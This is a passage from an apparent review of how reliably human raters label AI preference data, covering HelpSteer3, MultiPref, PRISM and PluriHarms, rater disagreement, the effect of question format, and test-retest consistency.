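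The RewardBench differences are small, so they call for some caution. In the same set of experiments, Wang and colleagues removed 42 prompts that shared some wording with RewardBench, and the score fell by 0.4 points. They consider that effect minimal, but it is as large as the apparent benefit of keeping only the closest three judgements. They also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report, so every figure partly reflects luck. In the 2025 paper, NVIDIA's researchers call the benchmark "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, because top scores exceed 95% and some of its wrong answers can be recognised by their formatting.

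RewardBench also can't show the main drawback of filtering. Each of its comparisons has an intended winner, so a reward model's score doesn't suffer if the model has never seen a question that divides people. Suppose five raters answer −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 3, so the second answer is recorded as better, although two of the five raters thought the first was much better. The average of all five is 0.2, which rounds to no preference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. That compromise is reasonable for a question about photosynthesis but harder to defend when raters disagree about values, because the reward model then learns one side's view as if nobody had objected.

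The filter is therefore a sensible way to build training data for many purposes, but it is a mistake to present the resulting kappa as inter-rater reliability. NVIDIA deserves credit for publishing the raw values in 2024, something few other developers do. Without them, outsiders could not tell how much of the 0.878 came from the raters and how much from the filter.

The HelpSteer3-Preference paper gives no raw kappa, in the main text or the appendices, and doesn't say what share of comparisons the filter removed. Wang and colleagues also applied a stricter rule, dropping any comparison that even one rater had called invalid. They credit the "high inter-rater reliability" partly to strict recruitment and quality control, and partly to the filtering. Recruitment may well have helped, but the 0.890 figure can't show that because it was measured after filtering.

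### What HelpSteer3 discloses about its raters

The 2025 paper reports rater composition much better. It lists more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries or regions, but the appendix gives the United Kingdom and Greece two codes each, so the true number of countries or regions is at most 75. Scale AI managed the raters for general questions, for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and for programming. Translated, a language-services company, managed the raters for the multilingual part, which covers 13 languages. STEM raters needed a relevant degree, programming raters needed work experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language.

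A table in the appendix gives the percentage of raters in each country for each part of the dataset. About 57% of the raters for general questions were in the United States, 17% in Britain and 11% in Canada. For programming, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. The table seems to count raters rather than judgements, so it doesn't show how much of the data each country's raters produced. The paper doesn't report the raters' ages or genders.

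Raters could search the web to check facts, but NVIDIA banned them from using AI tools, and both vendors took measures to enforce the ban. The ban matters for reliability as well as quality, because two raters who asked the same chatbot which answer was better would often agree without having judged independently.

The published guidelines are closer to a content analyst's codebook than anything OpenAI or Anthropic published with their early datasets. They rank the qualities that raters should consider, starting with overall helpfulness and then correctness. They also tie the strength of a preference to the helpfulness scores the same rater has just given. "Slightly better" requires a difference of at most one point, and "much better" requires at least two. If two answers seem tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. Because the rules are so specific, a raw kappa would have shown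 how far a detailed codebook can raise agreement on open-ended questions.

### Different vendors, different distributions

The parts of HelpSteer3 also differ in how strongly raters expressed their preferences. In the three parts that Scale AI managed, the final labels cluster around −2 and 2, which mean that one answer is clearly better. In Translated's multilingual part, they cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to express stronger preferences. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations that users had volunteered, and that this left less difference between the answers.

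The vendor alone doesn't explain the difference, because Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels cluster around 0 like Translated's. Nor does the prompt source, since the programming prompts also came from ShareGPT but their labels cluster around −2 and 2. The cause could be some combination of vendor, prompts, guidelines and subject matter. The published data can't separate these because no two vendors judged the same comparisons.

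The multilingual part has the lowest kappa, at 0.857, compared with 0.896 for general questions, because Translated's raters used the ends of the scale less than Scale AI's did. Kappa depends on the disagreement expected by chance as well as the observed disagreement, and chance disagreement is larger when labels are further apart. The two groups disagreed by about the same amount, with an average squared difference between two raters of about 0.9 in both parts, calculated from the published kappas and standard deviations.

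In training, NVIDIA gives a "much better" comparison three times the weight of a "slightly better" one, so a vendor whose raters choose "much better" more often has more influence on the reward model. A conventional reward model trained on all four parts together did worse on two benchmarks than one trained only on Scale AI's parts or only on Translated's. On RM-Bench, for example, the combined model scored 78.5%, compared with 79.9% and 82.4% for the separate models.

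The separate reward models also had different effects on answer length. In Scale AI's three parts, the preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer on average than the rejected ones, compared with 4% in the multilingual part. When NVIDIA trained a language model with the reward model from Scale AI's data, the language model's average answer on one benchmark grew from about 1,800 characters to 6,900. With the multilingual reward model, the length didn't change. Longer answers may often have been better, but the guidelines told raters that length should usually have no direct effect on their choice. A kappa near 0.90 doesn't rule out a shared preference for longer answers.

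Like the differences in strength, these differences in taste are hard to interpret because the languages, prompts and raters all changed along with the vendor. NVIDIA could have separated these factors fairly cheaply by sending the same few hundred English comparisons to both companies, with the same guidelines, and comparing the unfiltered judgements.

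## MultiPref and the unfiltered HelpSteer2 labels: why raters disagree

Filtering like NVIDIA's removes the comparisons that could show why raters disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied those comparisons in *Diverging Preferences*. They released the individual labels for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, when only aggregate labels had been public for either. Much of the disagreement they found looks like a difference of taste. If so, a developer who aims for a high alpha may be suppressing opinions that the data should record.

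### Two datasets with several raters per comparison

MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts. Four people judged each comparison: two experts, meaning people with a graduate degree in a relevant field, and two ordinary online workers. They could declare a tie or say that one answer was slightly or clearly better. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters in total, but *ResponseRank* (2025) and *RE-PO* (2025), two papers on training methods that use the dataset, count 227.

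In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer separately. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one answer's helpfulness score from the other's, and treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a clear one.

Weighted kappa is 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2. Subtracting scores may have lowered the HelpSteer2 figure, because each score has its own error. When NVIDIA had raters compare the same answers directly, the raw kappa was 0.489.

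Zhang and colleagues call a comparison "diverging" if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a clear preference. About 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons are diverging. The gap between the datasets is hard to interpret, because disagreement is more likely with more raters. If, in every comparison, 85% of people preferred the same answer, three raters would disagree on 38% of comparisons and four raters on 48%.

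### Ten causes of divided preferences

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging comparisons in each dataset. A comparison can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
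| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, a MultiPref user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Earlier research found that raters prefer longer answers on average, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

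When a prompt is underspecified, the two answers follow different reasonable readings of it. In HelpSteer2, for example, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer describes the database program in the first person, and the other imitates its command line.

Disagreements over refusals are common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The four refusal rows seem to overlap, since two are defined by the reason for a refusal and two by how many of the answers were refusals.

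Three of the researchers tested the list by independently coding 50 new comparisons from each dataset. Alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, using a version that gives partial credit when two coders choose overlapping sets of causes. Only the MultiPref value meets Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The samples are also small, so the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of about 10 points if it comes from 100 comparisons and 14 if it comes from 50. The list is good enough to show that style matters a lot, but not to rank causes that are a few points apart.

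Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error. The coding can't fully support this, because nobody asked the raters for their reasons. The "errors" in the table are errors in the models' answers, which some raters missed or forgave. The coding has no category for raters who weren't paying attention. If a rater clicked the wrong button in the necklace comparison, a researcher reading the two answers would probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

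Other records could help separate opinion from carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes an experiment that used mouse movements to track how raters read the answers. Raters often skipped the later part of an answer, but this was not associated with disagreement. They disagreed more on comparisons where they read in long, looping paths, which suggests that some disagreement comes from difficult choices.

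### Reward models on divided comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, once with a single majority label per comparison and once with every individual label. The table shows how strongly each model favoured one answer on comparisons held back from training, measured as the average probability it assigned to the answer it scored higher.

| Comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
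|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters declared a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverging, with clear preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the models favoured one answer as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the models were only three or four points less confident when raters were divided. Training on all the labels lowered the models' confidence on both kinds of comparison but barely improved their ability to distinguish the two. A prediction of 66% is reasonable for a comparison that splits raters two to one, but 67% is far too low for one on which they agree.

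The definition of "diverging" may explain part of this result. It requires at least one clear preference, while the agreed comparisons include some where every rater had only a slight preference. The answers in diverging pairs may therefore differ more from each other, and a reward model could reasonably score them further apart.

As an alternative, the researchers propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Their main version predicts an average and a standard deviation for each answer, and these determine a distribution for the difference between the two answers' scores. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear one. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the raters' labels.

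Suppose answer A leads answer B by one point on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, the model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer A. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 60% will prefer A and 23% will prefer B. A conventional reward model estimates only the one-point lead, so it makes the same prediction in both cases.

The researchers tested whether a model can spot disagreement by, in effect, giving it pairs of comparisons, one on which raters diverged and one on which they agreed, and checking how often it rated the first as more divisive. Guessing would score 0.50, and conventional reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The main distributional model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and a variant that predicts the full spread of helpfulness scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The main model predicted which answer raters preferred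 as well as a conventional one did.

These scores are modest, but the test labels are noisy too. If 90% of people prefer one answer, a panel of four will include at least one dissenter 34% of the time. If people are evenly split, the panel will be unanimous 12.5% of the time. Even a model that predicted the true split perfectly would therefore appear to make mistakes.

Later work has taken the idea further, including *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which uses both datasets. *RE-PO* takes the opposite approach, estimating how reliable each MultiPref rater is and giving unreliable raters less weight. The resulting language models did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers. But such a benchmark may not show the loss of minority views. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge declared a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging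 comparisons, about as often as in those where raters agreed (73%). When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer whose model refuses whenever some users would object will therefore lose points on the benchmark for those refusals.

### Separating the effects of items, raters and question format

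Disagreement can come from the comparison itself, from the people judging it, or from the way researchers ask the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate these by having 720 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each labelled several times. The 33 raters were computer science students with an hour of training. They were given no definition of "quality" because the researchers wanted their personal interpretations.

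The same two students judged each comparison twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer or neither, and said how large the difference was.

Weighted kappa was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for preferences, so the study doesn't support the common belief that people compare answers more reliably than they score them. Alpha for preferences was 0.44, which gives a rough idea of how reliable labels on HH-RLHF's texts can be, although the raters were not Anthropic's and hadn't written the prompts.

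Changing the format affected the labels about as much as changing the rater. Two students judging the same comparison picked the same option 59% of the time. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred a student's preference from the single scores, it matched that student's direct choice 60% of the time. On a five-step scale that includes the strength of the preference, students agreed with themselves across formats somewhat more than they agreed with each other (kappa 0.54 versus 0.43).

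The items with strong disagreement also differed between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' labels were at least three steps apart. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that few items are ambiguous under all conditions.

This is evidence against treating all disagreement as stable taste. If two raters disagree because one likes long answers and the other likes short ones, they should disagree on the same items in both formats. Differences in strictness explain some of the mismatch, since a strict rater and a generous one can give an answer very different scores and still agree that it is better than the alternative. The study didn't repeat either format, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the format and how much from raters being inconsistent.

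To study the effect of raters, Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models' disagreements overlapped with the students' by less than 0.07, but this is little evidence of how one group of people differs from another. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares two groups of people, MultiPref's experts and its online workers. They disagreed substantially about individual comparisons but ranked the six models in the dataset identically. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with a probability of 0.86. A ranking of a few models can therefore look reliable even when the individual labels depend heavily on who gave them.

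### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

A comparison forces raters to pick a winner, or at best declare a tie, even if they would accept both answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge each answer separately as acceptable or not. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which some people would give as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others as 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A reward model trained on majority labels learns to favour only one of these answers.

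Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, two or more answers each had support from at least two participants. Training on a single winner would discard the other acceptable answers. Chua and colleagues call this lost support "hidden consensus".

The 79% shows that participants were easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed on which answers were acceptable. They accepted answers in 625 of their 963 judgements, or 65%. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support.

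Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner distorts the results. Answer A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. But answers tied for first place on 44 prompts, and the tie-breaking rule could account for most of A's lead. If acceptances were random and ties were broken alphabetically, A would win on about 56 prompts, B on 31 and C on 19.

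Better evidence comes from the participants' written reasons. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted another that explained the tension between national identity and business communication. A vote for the best answer would have recorded only the first answer. Chua and colleagues are right that the format of the question can hide agreement, though their main statistic doesn't show how often this happens.

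### The case against a high alpha as a target

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), in a review of research on data labelling, call the habit a "consensus trap". Applied to preference data, the argument runs as follows:

1. Alpha treats all disagreement as error.
2. Much disagreement about preferences is a real difference between people.
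3. A high alpha may therefore be unattainable, and pursuing it may make the data worse.

Every mismatch between raters lowers alpha, whatever the cause. Content analysts can call these mismatches errors because they expect every rater to apply the same standard. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) asks which standard that is when several labels are plausible. Plank reserves "error" for slips such as lapses of attention, and uses "human label variation" for differences that remain when people give their best judgement.

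Ambiguous material is one source of such variation. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had people label the relations between medical terms in sentences. One sentence says that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader may infer that antibiotics treat typhus, while a more literal reader will say the sentence doesn't state this. Aroyo and Welty consider the disagreement useful because it identifies an unclear sentence.

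It remains uncertain how much disagreement about AI answers is of this kind. Zhang and colleagues' examples make it hard to blame carelessness for all of it, but Dsouza and Kovatchev's students often changed their labels when the format changed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters may also disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. These raters are answering different questions, so their labels don't show that they want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy is a clearer question, whereas a real difference in values might justify a model that adapts to each user.

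Any real differences between raters limit how high alpha can be. Suppose careful raters are evenly split on 30% of comparisons and unanimous on the rest, with both answers chosen equally often overall. Alpha is then 0.70, and better training or more attentive raters can't raise it. To reach 0.80, a developer would have to change the comparisons, the raters or the question.

Each of these changes can damage the data. Screening and filtering can remove people or comparisons because of a minority view. Aroyo and Welty found that detailed instructions can raise agreement without improving quality, because they force raters to give labels they don't think are valid. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a cautionary example from content analysis, in which researchers who worked hard to achieve high agreement on violence in television programmes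 ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Their coding was reliable, but few viewers would have recognised it as a measure of violence.

### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on what the developer asked raters to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which tell raters to apply the developer's rule, from descriptive ones, which ask for their own view. A company that wants a model to follow its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find offensive needs descriptive ones.

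Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 200 Twitter posts and 60 raters, whom they divided at random into three groups of 20.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

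The detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 on the same posts, so low agreement on a subjective topic is not inevitable. The short definition worked no better than asking for personal opinions, and mostly the same posts divided raters under both. Raters seem to fall back on their own views when a rule lacks detail. This could easily happen when a developer asks raters for the "more helpful" answer and provides little else.

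Outsiders can read the detailed guidelines and object to their definition of hate speech. Low kappa in that group would have meant that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. This is why Röttger and colleagues call disagreement under prescriptive instructions a "call to action".

Röttger and colleagues argue that under descriptive instructions, an agreement statistic can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the raters or the data. A threshold of 0.80 therefore makes no sense under these instructions, and neither does deleting dissenting labels to reach it. Röttger and colleagues don't consider descriptive or prescriptive instructions better in general, but they warn against failing to choose between them, because the resulting data neither represent people's opinions properly nor apply one rule consistently.

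### Why disagreement is a reason to disclose more

The value of preserving disagreement is a good reason not to apply one threshold to every dataset or filter out dissent, but it doesn't justify withholding agreement figures or raw labels. Plank doubts the traditional definition of reliability but still asks developers to release individual labels for at least part of the data, along with information about the raters and how they worked. Studying disagreement requires the same overlap sample as computing alpha, and Zhang and colleagues could begin their work only once they had the individual labels.

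Where developers put those labels also matters. *Whose Gold?* describes HelpSteer2 as containing only aggregated scores, although the individual scores are in a separate folder.

Descriptive data need many raters per item. Four are too few to tell an even split from a 75–25 one, and Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. A less ambitious aim is an average that another panel from the same pool would roughly reproduce. By the Spearman-Brown formula, MultiPref's kappa of 0.268 for single raters implies a reliability of about 0.59 for the average of four, and reaching 0.80 would take 11 raters per comparison.

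To distinguish raters with opposite opinions from raters who choose at random, a developer has to show some raters the same comparison again, because adding more raters won't separate the two groups.

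## PRISM: known raters, and ratings that change when repeated

PRISM, a dataset of conversations between paid participants and AI models, records far more about its raters than OpenAI, Anthropic or NVIDIA recorded about theirs. But participants chose what to talk about, so almost no two people judged the same answers and nobody can compute how well they agreed. PRISM does contain some accidental repeats, where one person scored the same answer more than once. Other researchers have used these, along with near-duplicates in another dataset, PluriHarms, to check whether raters agree with themselves.

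### A survey linked to every score

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Their British and American samples roughly match each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to balance the regions. The participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English.

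Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers. From the second message on, participants rated two answers from whichever model they had scored highest. The conversations produced 68,371 scored answers.

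Each score has a code that links it to the rater's survey. Kirk and colleagues also published a guide to every variable and a data statement, which describes who produced the data and how. An outsider can therefore count how many scores came from each country or leave out particular raters, which is impossible with Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The researchers gave raters no guidelines on what makes an answer good because they wanted people's own views.

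Kirk and colleagues used the linked survey to test how much the choice of raters matters. When they ranked the models using random samples of 100 participants, the results varied so much that the top ten were roughly level. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another gained seven in Africa, though some of that movement is probably noise too. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick among four answers.

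### The cost of letting people write their own prompts

Free choice brought in topics that a company might never have thought to include, but it left almost no overlap between raters. Some participants did ask nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that preferences still differed within such groups, but the answers being rated differed as well. If the interface picked the four models at random, two people with the same question shared at least two models only about 15% of the time.

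PRISM could have measured agreement by asking every participant to score the same ten answers after their own conversations. The models' answers were limited to about 50 words, so this would have added only a few minutes to a 70-minute task.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite design. In that study, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 requests to an AI model by how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (how to traffic children). The raters also answered questions about their background, values and empathy. Researchers can use this design to study both agreement and composition, but only for requests they chose themselves.

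### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

People don't always have an opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when researchers asked the same people the same policy questions months apart, many people's answers were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. People gave these answers, which Converse called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

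Psychologists have found that people also form preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher score. They respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate. Such constructed preferences are sincere, but a change of wording can reverse them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*) that developers should check for both before deciding how to combine raters' choices. If a rater has no opinion about an answer, no vote, average or personalised model can recover one.

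### The repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for prompts that the same person had rated more than once. They compared prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM were inconsistent.

That percentage is weak evidence about whether people contradict themselves, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer better. An appendix to the paper also gives a very different count for PRISM, with 43,933 similar pairs and a gap of at least 15 points in 55% of them, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

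The stronger evidence is 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
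| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the task | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeats the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The percentages describe only repeats with a gap of at least 15 points. The paper doesn't report how many identical repeats had smaller gaps, so we can't use the 57% to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The cases are also an unusual sample, since 18 of the 44 were just people greeting or thanking the model.

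The researchers did the classification themselves and report no agreement statistic for it. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and take this as support for their categories. But one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content, which nearly guarantees that result.

PRISM's design may also explain some of the gaps more simply. From the second message on, raters scored two answers from the same model at the same time, and short answers could easily be identical. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeated scores as coming from different occasions, but some of their examples look like a single moment in one conversation. In one, a user says thank you and the reply mentions tips on investing money. The same person is unlikely to have received that exact reply in two separate conversations. Someone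 shown two identical answers might move one slider just to have a winner, or leave the other alone. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale.

### Near-duplicates in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared scores within seven pairs of similar requests. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%).

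However, similar requests in PluriHarms were often meant to get different scores. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harm. In one of these pairs, both requests ask how to win children's trust online, but one is about children under 12 and the other is about teenagers. About 106 of the 240 gaps went in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues expected, so those raters were noticing a difference rather than contradicting themselves.

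A stricter count is more informative. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 47 of 281 cases (16.7%) had a gap of more than 30 points. On the other four pairs, 31 of 392 raters scored the milder request more than 15 points above the worse one. The total is 78 of 673, or 11.6%.

Even some of these may not be mistakes, because a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse. In the most extreme case, which involved a nuclear reactor, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. But raters on average scored the first request 15 points higher, so many of them evidently thought it sounded worse. A pair about finding security flaws in software is better evidence of inconsistency. The average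 scores for the two versions were only about a point apart, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

A follow-up survey adds little because it had only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to equivalent requests.

### Could the raters just have been careless?

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that carelessness alone can't explain the gaps, because the PluriHarms raters had passed attention checks and scored clear-cut requests sensibly. Raters who pass a check can still lapse 100 requests later, but the data include stronger evidence for the claim. One of the three equivalent pairs consists of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Only 5% of raters scored those two questions more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% for the software pair and 24% for the reactor pair.

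If raters occasionally set the slider at random, large gaps should be *more* common on the harmless pair. Its usual scores are near 6, so about 64% of random scores would be more than 30 points away, compared with about 40% for the software pair, whose usual scores are near 50. Lapses of attention therefore explain only a small part of the inconsistency on the two harder pairs. The rest could come from the wording, or from raters who had only a vague idea of how dangerous the requests were.

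### Filtering raters by consistency

The same paper reports that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of requests. The appendix doesn't support that number. When the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from the more consistent half, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%). When they drew from the less consistent half, it changed on 11 requests (7.3%). The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts would change with a random split of the raters into halves.

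To measure consistency for this test, they divided the variance of each rater's scores within a topic by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. This measure doesn't use repeated or similar requests.

Filtering by this ratio could remove raters who consider each request and keep those who react to the topic. Suppose someone gives five requests about self-harm, from harmless to dangerous, scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and spreads scores just as widely on every other topic. This rater has distinguished the requests well but has a ratio of about 1. Someone who gives 80 to anything that mentions self-harm and 20 to anything about money has a ratio near 0. The filter also favours strict raters, because the more "consistent" half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

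Nobody has yet shown that filtering of this kind improves a model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question and acknowledge that models trained on human feedback work well in practice. Random inconsistency mostly averages out with enough data, as in the advertising benchmark by Ai and colleagues, but the effect of wording doesn't, because the same wording pushes every rater who reads it in the same direction.

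### What repeats add to alpha

Test-retest consistency shows how much of the disagreement that alpha measures could come from lasting differences between people. Let A be the share of comparisons on which two raters agree, and S the share on which a rater who sees the comparison again makes the same choice. If each repeat is a fresh judgement, then

1 − A = (1 − S) + V

Here V is the extra disagreement that arises because raters differ in their probability of choosing the first answer. It equals twice the variance of that probability across raters, averaged over comparisons. Rearranging gives V = S − A.

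The table applies this to raters who agree with each other 73% of the time, as in OpenAI's summarisation project. Alpha is about 0.46 in every row.

| Raters repeat their own choice | Disagreement from inconsistency | Disagreement from differences between raters |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 points | 2 points |
| 85% | 15 points | 12 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 22 points |

In the top row, almost all of the disagreement is noise, so a model that adapts to each user would have little to learn. In the bottom row, most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters, which a majority vote would hide. Since V can't be negative, raters must agree with themselves at least as often as with each other.

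S − A is best treated as an upper limit on real differences in preference. Raters who remember their first choice may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes S too high. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, raters who each stick to their own reading of the instructions will also give the same answers on any retest. But if people really change their minds between sessions, S will be lower and the limit too low.

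### Two small retest studies

Two 2026 studies deliberately repeated items and got very different results. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studied AI assistants that remember facts about their users. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal memories and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

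Participants repeated their choice 59% of the time when their first preference had been slight and 74% when it had been strong. That difference is plausible, but with only 75 comparisons it could be chance (the standard error is about 11 points). Participants could also call the answers about the same, so some of the 32% who didn't repeat their choice may have moved to a tie instead of switching sides. Still, they were judging answers to their own questions, so they should have had clearer opinions than a typical rater judging answers to a stranger's. The researchers responded by testing their models only on strong preferences.

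Each participant judged different questions, so agreement between raters cannot be calculated and subtracted from the 68% self-consistency figure. That figure also cannot be applied to other datasets. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters, for example, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so they must have been at least that consistent with themselves.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured agreement both within and between raters, although their raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. Eight people rated overall similarity, meaning and form on a five-point scale. Each rated three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the two answers in reverse order. Across the 24 repeats for each kind of rating, no score moved by more than one point, but alpha between raters was only 0.37 for overall similarity, 0.33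 for meaning and 0.61 for form.

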